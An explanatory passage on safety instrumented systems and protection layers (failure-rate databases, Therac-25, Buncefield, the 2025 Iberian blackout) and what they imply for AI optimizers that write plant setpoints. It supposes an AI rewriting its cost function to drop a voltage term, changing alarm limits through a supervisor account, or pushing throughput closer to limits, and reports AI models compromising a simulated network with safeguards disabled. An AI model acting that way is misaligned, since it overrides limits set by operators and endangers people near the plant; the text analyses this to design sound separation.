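In records from German chemical companies, valves seem far more reliable than the Norwegian ones. *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz, 2022) analysed a failure database run by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in process plants. From 2017 to 2019, its members recorded 1,392 failures of valves and associated equipment in 1,471 million operating hours. The analysis classed 72 of these failures as random, dangerous and undetected. The paper puts the rate of such failures below 0.1 per million hours at a 90%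 confidence limit.

Most of the other failures were systematic, meaning they came from causes such as a poor choice of valve, faulty installation or incorrect maintenance. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz exclude systematic failures from the design calculation because they do not occur evenly over time and better engineering can prevent them. Ottermo and colleagues include them in their failure rates, reasoning that they will happen anyway.

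The choice has a large effect on the reactor. Suppose its trip consists of a pressure transmitter at SINTEF's rate and one valve, with the logic unit left out. If demands are so frequent that every failure leads to an accident, the three valve rates give:

| Valve data | Valve failures per million hours | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| German, random failures only | 0.1 | one in about 200 years |
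| Norwegian riser valves, if tested yearly | 1.5 | one in 58 years |
| Norwegian riser valves, if tested every six months | 3.0 | one in 33 years |

Part of the difference is probably real, because riser valves are often large and handle untreated fluids from the well. But the inclusive figure is the safer starting point for a plant whose AI can change the operating conditions. A valve chosen for the wrong fluid or pressure counts as a systematic failure, and an optimizer that moves the process to new conditions can make a suitable valve unsuitable. Even the most favourable row is about a hundred times worse than the reactor would need if demands became arbitrarily frequent.

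NAMUR also says that devices in use are often much more reliable than their makers indicate, which would allow longer intervals between tests. SINTEF's researchers also often find that reliability in use doesn't match the certificates, but they suspect makers of leaving out failures that occur during installation and operation. Companies save money by testing less often, so a database that excludes systematic failures deserves some caution as an argument for longer intervals.

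Neither database can count the failures that tests fail to reveal. If a yearly test detects a fraction $c$ of the dangerous failures and a complete overhaul finds the rest after a time $T$, SINTEF's handbook gives

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx c\,\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}+(1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

For the reactor's trip, with $c$ at 90% and an overhaul every ten years, this is 0.017 instead of 0.0088. The yearly test misses a tenth of failures, and these contribute more than the nine tenths it finds because they can stay hidden until the next overhaul.

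### Spurious trips and bypasses

The last column of the transmitter table includes failures that shut a plant down for no reason. If every safe failure caused such a shutdown, a single pressure transmitter would cause a spurious trip about once in 200 years and a level transmitter about once in 27 years. A plant with 50 level trips, each with one transmitter, would have almost two spurious trips a year from these failures alone.

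Spurious trips make it harder to judge an AI by its shutdown record. Companies often install new control software during a maintenance shutdown, when technicians may also replace old transmitters. If the plant then trips less often, the new transmitters may be the reason. A useful log has to separate real demands from spurious trips.

Failure rates do not cover bypasses either, since a trip that somebody has switched off for maintenance has not failed. When demands are frequent, a few hours of bypass can outweigh all the trip's hardware failures, so a plant with an AI supervisor may need an accurate record of bypass hours more than a better estimate of the failure rate $\lambda$.

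Norwegian companies are building a common format for such records. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a project of the same name, in which researchers and industry partners have designed a machine-readable file for each safety device, with separate parts for test results, failures, demands and bypasses. In a pilot, operators use the format to send inventory and failure data on gas detectors and shutdown valves to SINTEF for future editions of the handbook.

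### AI with control of real equipment

Google announced in 2018 that an AI was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. A local control system checked each action against its own constraints, and operators could take back control at any time. In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run a distillation column for 35 days at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. In both cases the AI chose setpoints or valve positions, so it acted as the optimizer and did not rewrite another optimizer's cost function.

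Both accounts come from the companies involved. Even a complete, independent record of a 35-day run would contain little information about protection. A safety function that normally faces one demand in ten years has about a 1% chance of facing one in 35 days, so a good controller and a fairly bad one would both be expected to finish the run without a trip.

Vendors are now adding AI "agents" to industrial control systems, a term that covers software with very different powers. In July 2026, Emerson introduced AI agents for Ovation, its control platform for power and water plants. The company says they help operators resolve issues faster (*Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*, Automation World, 2026). This vendor claim is about how quickly people work, so it provides no evidence about demands on a safety trip.

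An agent that only gives advice can still increase demands on the safety functions if operators accept nearly everything it suggests. But it cannot act faster than they do, and a plant can record who approved each change. The air-drying agent described earlier has more power because it writes setpoints itself, within limits that the plant's own software enforces. A useful operating record for such an agent would list the values it can write, how often the limits stopped it, and how many demands reached the safety functions.

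### Protection at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle accelerators have long combined constant tuning with separate protection. The energy stored in a proton beam is the number of bunches times the protons per bunch times the energy of each proton. Physicists want all three to be large, but increasing any of them increases the damage a stray beam can do. The magnets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also store around 10 gigajoules, divided among separate sectors.

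*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes several separate protection and control systems at the LHC. Machine protection prevents damage from the energy in the beams and magnets, for example by aborting the beam. An access safety system protects people by linking the conditions for entering the tunnel to the state of the accelerator. ATLAS, one of the large detectors, has a control system that prepares its equipment for taking data, and a separate, redundant safety system that can override the control system. A plant's BPCS and SIS are divided in much the same way. The paper describes the architecture and does not test an AI, so the LHC is a precedent only for the layout.

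According to the paper, safety also depends on the whole configuration and on the path from one configuration to another. Beam intensity, magnet current and open access doors may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. A process plant has the same problem when a trip monitors only one variable, as in the earlier hotter-feed example. The LHC's designers also had to revise their assumptions after a helium release in 2008 exceeded the worst case in an earlier risk analysis.

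### Comparing demands before and after

To learn whether an AI optimizer makes a plant need its protection systems more often, someone has to compare demand rates before and after the optimizer is installed. The Norwegian and German databases can't be used to answer this question because they sort failures by equipment type, not by the software that chose the plant's operating point.

Real demands on safety equipment are also rare. In 2025, Norwegian offshore facilities recorded five hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, or about one per facility every 15 years. That year, technicians ran roughly 17,000 tests of gas detectors. Operating records therefore contain far more evidence on whether equipment works than on how often a plant needs it.

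If an AI doubled the demand rate, a company comparing equal periods before and after the change would need about 54 demands, 18 before and 36 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A plant with 50 safety functions, each facing one demand in ten years, would need more than seven years of records across both periods, and longer if demands came in clusters. A large increase is much easier to detect. Any operator would notice the reactor's jump in demands at 96 bar within weeks.

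Near misses give an earlier warning. In the reactor's Gaussian model, the pressure rises through 98 bar about three times a day when its mean is 95 bar, and 32 times a day when its mean is 96 bar. One day of pressure records would reveal the change before the trip had acted. Estimating the demand rate from these excursions still depends on how the rare fluctuations are distributed.

Simulation can supply some of the missing events. Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, simulate two reactors using a method that divides the path from normal operation to an accident into stages. The computer counts how often the simulated process reaches the first stage, then starts many new runs from each stage and records the share that reach the next. Multiplying the first rate by all these shares gives the frequency of the accident without simulating years of uneventful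 operation. Engineers could use this method to estimate the demand rate under new cost weights before the plant adopts them, but the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the simulator's model of random disturbances.

A before-and-after comparison also needs similar plants that did not install the AI, because a company may buy an optimizer after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Reporting is another problem, since the Norwegian figures come from companies' voluntary and mandatory reports (Vinnem, 2025, *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas*). Havtil notes that the companies' figures for outstanding repairs to surfaces, insulation and passive fire protection are lower than its audits of some operators indicate.

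The demand and bypass fields in the APOS 2.0 format would provide much of the data for such a comparison. Companies would have to add the dates when an AI gained or lost write access and the limits on what it could write at the time.

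## Accidents and attacks involving protection layers

Failure databases record how often a valve or transmitter breaks, but not how several protection layers failed in the same accident. Accident investigations can explain that, and one well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible. But investigations are a poor source of failure rates, because few people write reports about trips that worked.

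### One software error in two radiotherapy machines

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The earlier Therac-20 also had a computer but kept the hardware interlocks of older machines, which blocked the beam if the equipment was set up incorrectly. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

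Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In both, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within seconds. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger electron beam, with a metal target between the beam and the patient. The software registered only part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. Both patients died.

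According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. On a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, quick edits of this kind blew fuses.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are the closest case to a natural experiment on separation, because the same error occurred on two machines with different protection. The Therac-20's interlocks shared the beam and the moving parts with the control system, but did not depend on its software to determine whether the beam was safe. On the Therac-25, one program both set up the treatment and checked it, so a single error could make both the setup and the check fail.

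The comparison is limited because the machines also differed in other ways, and the shared error accounts for only two of the six accidents. There was never an official investigation, and Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that only partial information exists on how the company developed the software. But the main inference doesn't depend on accident statistics. It depends on the error's known effects on each machine, and on one of them a separate layer protected the patient from the error.

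The interlocks also hid the error. The blown fuses were treated as a nuisance, and for years nobody traced them to the software. This made the Therac-20's software look more reliable than it was, and the company reused some of it in the Therac-25. A safety filter can mislead people in the same way. A manager who looks only at the trip record might conclude that the AI is safe and the filter unnecessary, even when the number of corrections the filter has made suggests otherwise.

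An AI that rewrites cost weights is unlikely to introduce a coding error like the one in Tyler. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25's coding errors unusual, because most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as a condition that nobody specified. Cutting $\rho$ is closer to a requirements error, because the optimizer's code still works but optimizes for the wrong goal. An interlock that blocks a dangerous beam works against both kinds of error, because it blocks the beam regardless of why it is dangerous.

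Calling a protection layer "hardware" no longer gives much assurance. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that the hardware backups still in use are often controlled by software. Engineers assessing a modern trip therefore have to find out who can write to the software that controls it.

### The switch that needed a padlock

Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, had the separate layer that the Therac-25 lacked. Each large tank had a gauge with three alarms, and an independent switch that was meant to stop the filling. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by HSE and the Environment Agency, describes what happened at Tank 912 in December 2005:

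1. At 18:50 on Saturday, 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to the tank.
2. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling.
3. The gauge's three alarms stayed silent, because they all used its reading and the reading had stopped below their limits.
4. The petrol reached the independent switch, which should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves. Nothing happened.
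5. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof.
6. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour cloud.

By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

The three alarms were effectively one layer, because they all relied on the same gauge and none sounded when it stuck. The switch was separate from them in almost every way an engineer would check. It had its own sensor, a weight that the tank's floating lid would lift, and it could close the valves without input from the gauge or action by the supervisors.

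The weak point was a small lever for testing the switch. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit without overfilling the tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back in service. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place, but the manufacturer had not made this clear to the installers, who seem to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering and installed the switch without it in July 2004.

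So the switch could pass its periodic test and be out of action minutes later. The earlier formula for PFDavg, $\lambda\tau/2$, assumes that each test leaves the device working. If a test disables the device with a small probability $q$, and nobody notices until the next test, then

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}+q.$$

If $q$ were 1%, the PFDavg of the reactor's trip would rise from 0.0088 to about 0.019, which is SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. Testing more often reduces only the first term. Checking after each test that the device is back in service reduces the second. The manufacturer later fitted a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

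#### How two layers came to depend on each other

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not record the failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

The eight supervisors had also come to use the alarms to control filling, each in a different way. When storage was short, they sometimes let the level pass the highest of the three alarms. An alarm that people use to decide when to stop filling is part of normal control, so it no longer warns that normal control has failed. An optimizer can make an alarm useless as a warning in the same way, as the reactor's optimizer did when it settled above the alarm limit.

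The Competent Authority describes a circle in which the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, and the switch, which was often left disabled, made it more dependent on the gauge. Nobody in management examined the two together. No wire or program connected them, but one contractor maintained the gauges and had supplied and installed the switch, and the same people were responsible for keeping both in working order.

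An AI supervisor at such a site could have made things worse without touching the switch. Throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and full tanks left supervisors little room for error. An AI rewarded for throughput would have had reason to fill the tanks closer to the top. The gauge system's security settings also let everyone in the control room change the alarm limits. The investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. But an AI using a supervisor's account could have changed the limits on all three alarms, although it could not have moved the lever.

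The control system's tank display also included a red emergency stop button that had never been connected. Several supervisors believed that it worked. Any supervisor, human or AI, that relied on the display to identify the safeguards would have wrongly included the button.

This accident shows that a trip can be independent by design and still be useless for months, though one accident cannot establish how often separate trips are out of service. Site staff knew in April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they used the tank for almost three months before the new one was fitted. A neighbouring tank had operated without a working switch for at least nine months. IEC 61511's independence clauses address design, but only inspection and a reliable defect log would have revealed the state of these switches.

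### Separation by network

Nobody was trying to defeat the protection at Buncefield. According to the US government, attackers gained access to a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, and their intrusion led to emergency shutdowns. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

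The test used a company network rather than a plant safety network, so its results don't measure how easily a model could reach a trip. Together, the two cases suggest that if a plant relies on its network to keep an AI away from the trip, someone has to test that separation, because a network diagram is not enough.

### Trips that helped bring down a power grid

Unlike the protection at Tyler and Buncefield, which failed to act, the protection at power plants across south-western Spain acted on 28 April 2025 and helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final investigation report. Recovery took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

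A panel of 49 experts convened under ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, investigated the blackout and found no single cause. It was the first blackout in Europe to come from rising voltage.

Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy on average. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, a setting called fixed power factor. When such a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, which raised the voltage even if it was already too high.

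The table gives the last minute and a half, using the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's summary.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
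| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | the last link to France disconnects |

Albustami and Taha explain the feedback between these events in *The Iberian Blackout*. At a typical power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output, so the first reduction of 500 MW removed roughly 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped. Each further trip removed more absorption, which raised the voltage at the relays of plants that were still connected.

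A simplified example with illustrative figures shows when such a cascade continues. Suppose three plants disconnect at 435, 438 and 441 kV, and each disconnection raises the grid's voltage by 4 kV. The grid is at 434 kV when a small disturbance adds 1 kV. The first plant trips, raising the voltage to 439 kV. This trips the second plant, raising it to 443 kV, which trips the third. The voltage ends at 447 kV, 13 kV above where it started. If fast voltage control had cancelled half of each 4 kV rise, the voltage would have stopped at 437 kV after one trip. If all three plants had stayed connected up to 440 kV, none would have tripped.

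Spain had little of either safeguard. Its rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some relays tripped at voltages below the required limit, and some had no delay to let a brief spike pass. Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to connect them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.

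#### What the relays protected

The relays were separate layers in the same sense as the reactor's trip, although they were not safety instrumented functions under IEC 61511. They measured a voltage, compared it with a limit and disconnected the equipment independently of the plant's controller. A fault at one plant would normally trip one relay, but all the relays were connected to the same grid, so a rise in grid voltage reached them all within seconds.

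Many relays also measured voltages that the grid operator didn't see. Albustami and Taha report that the 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV just before the first trip, within the usual European limit of 420 kV. EPRI, an electricity research institute, explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side of the transformers, where the protection acted. Many renewable plants were connected through shared substations, so one relay could disconnect several plants that had no fault.

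Disconnection is the safe state for a relay's owner, because equipment with no voltage on it cannot be damaged by overvoltage. The grid has no such safe state, because it needs generation to match demand at every moment. Here it also needed those plants to absorb reactive power, so a trip that protected a transformer caused a new disturbance for everyone else on the grid.

The grid's last line of defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when a shortage of generation lowers the frequency. It worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because the problem was high voltage. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of loads and pumps among the changes that raised the voltage further. The designers had prepared mainly for loss of frequency, so the collapse, which affected two countries, illustrates the earlier objection about unidentified hazards.

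The official scale for grading grid incidents was not designed for events as fast as the blackout in Spain. According to a section of the report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. An operator who tracked safety by counting these violations would have recorded none in Spain that day.

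The case is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence on how much each factor contributed. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. But some plant owners had no fault recordings, according to a passage of the report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), so the panel could not identify why certain units tripped. Some of these units may have disconnected for reasons other than voltage.

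### One AI at many sites

The blackout is relevant here because many plants reduced output within the same minute, as the first row of the table shows, though no account attributes the blackout to an AI. Power Magazine attributes fast changes in output partly to market schedules, which give many plants the same reason to change at the same moment. According to ENTSO-E, when plants at fixed power factor change their setpoints quickly, the voltage also changes quickly, sometimes about as fast as when an operator switches equipment on or off.

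An AI that writes setpoints at many sites could have the same effect. Suppose it runs 50 solar plants at fixed power factor and each changes its output by 10 MW. If the plants move up or down independently, the changes largely cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{50}\times10\approx70$ MW and 14 MVAr. If the AI lowers all 50 together, the total is 500 MW and 100 MVAr, as much as in the first row of the table. Each site's output still changes by only 10 MW, so there would be no reason for a local check to reject it.

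This can happen even if the sites do not share a single AI. Fifty separate copies of one model, given the same price forecast, would probably make similar choices without communicating.

Records kept at each site would not reveal the problem either. If 20 plants each have one trip demand every ten years, and the demands are independent, the grid loses one plant about twice a year and can easily cope. If one faulty AI update every ten years causes all the demands instead, each plant still records one demand in ten years, and its reliability calculation is still correct. But the trips, working correctly, then take all 20 plants off the grid at once.

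However, a single AI can see all the sites, so it could spread its changes out. Fifty owners reacting to the same price have little incentive to do this. If the AI moved one plant a minute, the 500 MW reduction would take 50 minutes and remove about 2 MVAr of absorption a minute, which would give operators time to connect reactors by hand. This benefit lasts only while the AI's objective includes the grid's voltage, and an AI that can rewrite its optimizer's cost function can remove the voltage term.

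Limits on the rate of change are more dependable if the AI cannot rewrite them. The panel recommends smoothing rapid changes in power through connection requirements or controller settings, but an AI supervisor may be able to rewrite a controller setting. A fixed ramp limit at each plant slows every change, but 50 plants can still move together within their limits, so someone also has to limit their combined change. When updating the AI itself, a company can start with one site and wait before changing the others. A faulty update then trips one plant, which warns the company before it updates the rest.

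The panel's approach keeps the relays independent. It asks grid operators to check that the relays' limits fit the system's needs, and wants small solar units to be able to ride through brief periods of high voltage. Engineers can make those changes in advance, after checking what voltage the equipment can withstand and for how long. A more ambitious approach would let a grid-wide AI hold off individual trips when the system needs the plants to stay connected. A few more seconds of connection might have helped in Spain, but the AI could then override any relay, and one error could expose equipment at all the sites to damaging voltages.

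In a process plant, several reactors may vent to one flare when they trip, and engineers size the flare for the number they expect to vent at once. If one AI writes the limits for all the reactors, a single bad value can trip them all in the same minute. Each trip would work as designed, but together they could overload the flare. Engineers therefore have to treat the AI as a common cause of trips when they size the flare, just as they would a power failure that stops every cooling pump on the site.
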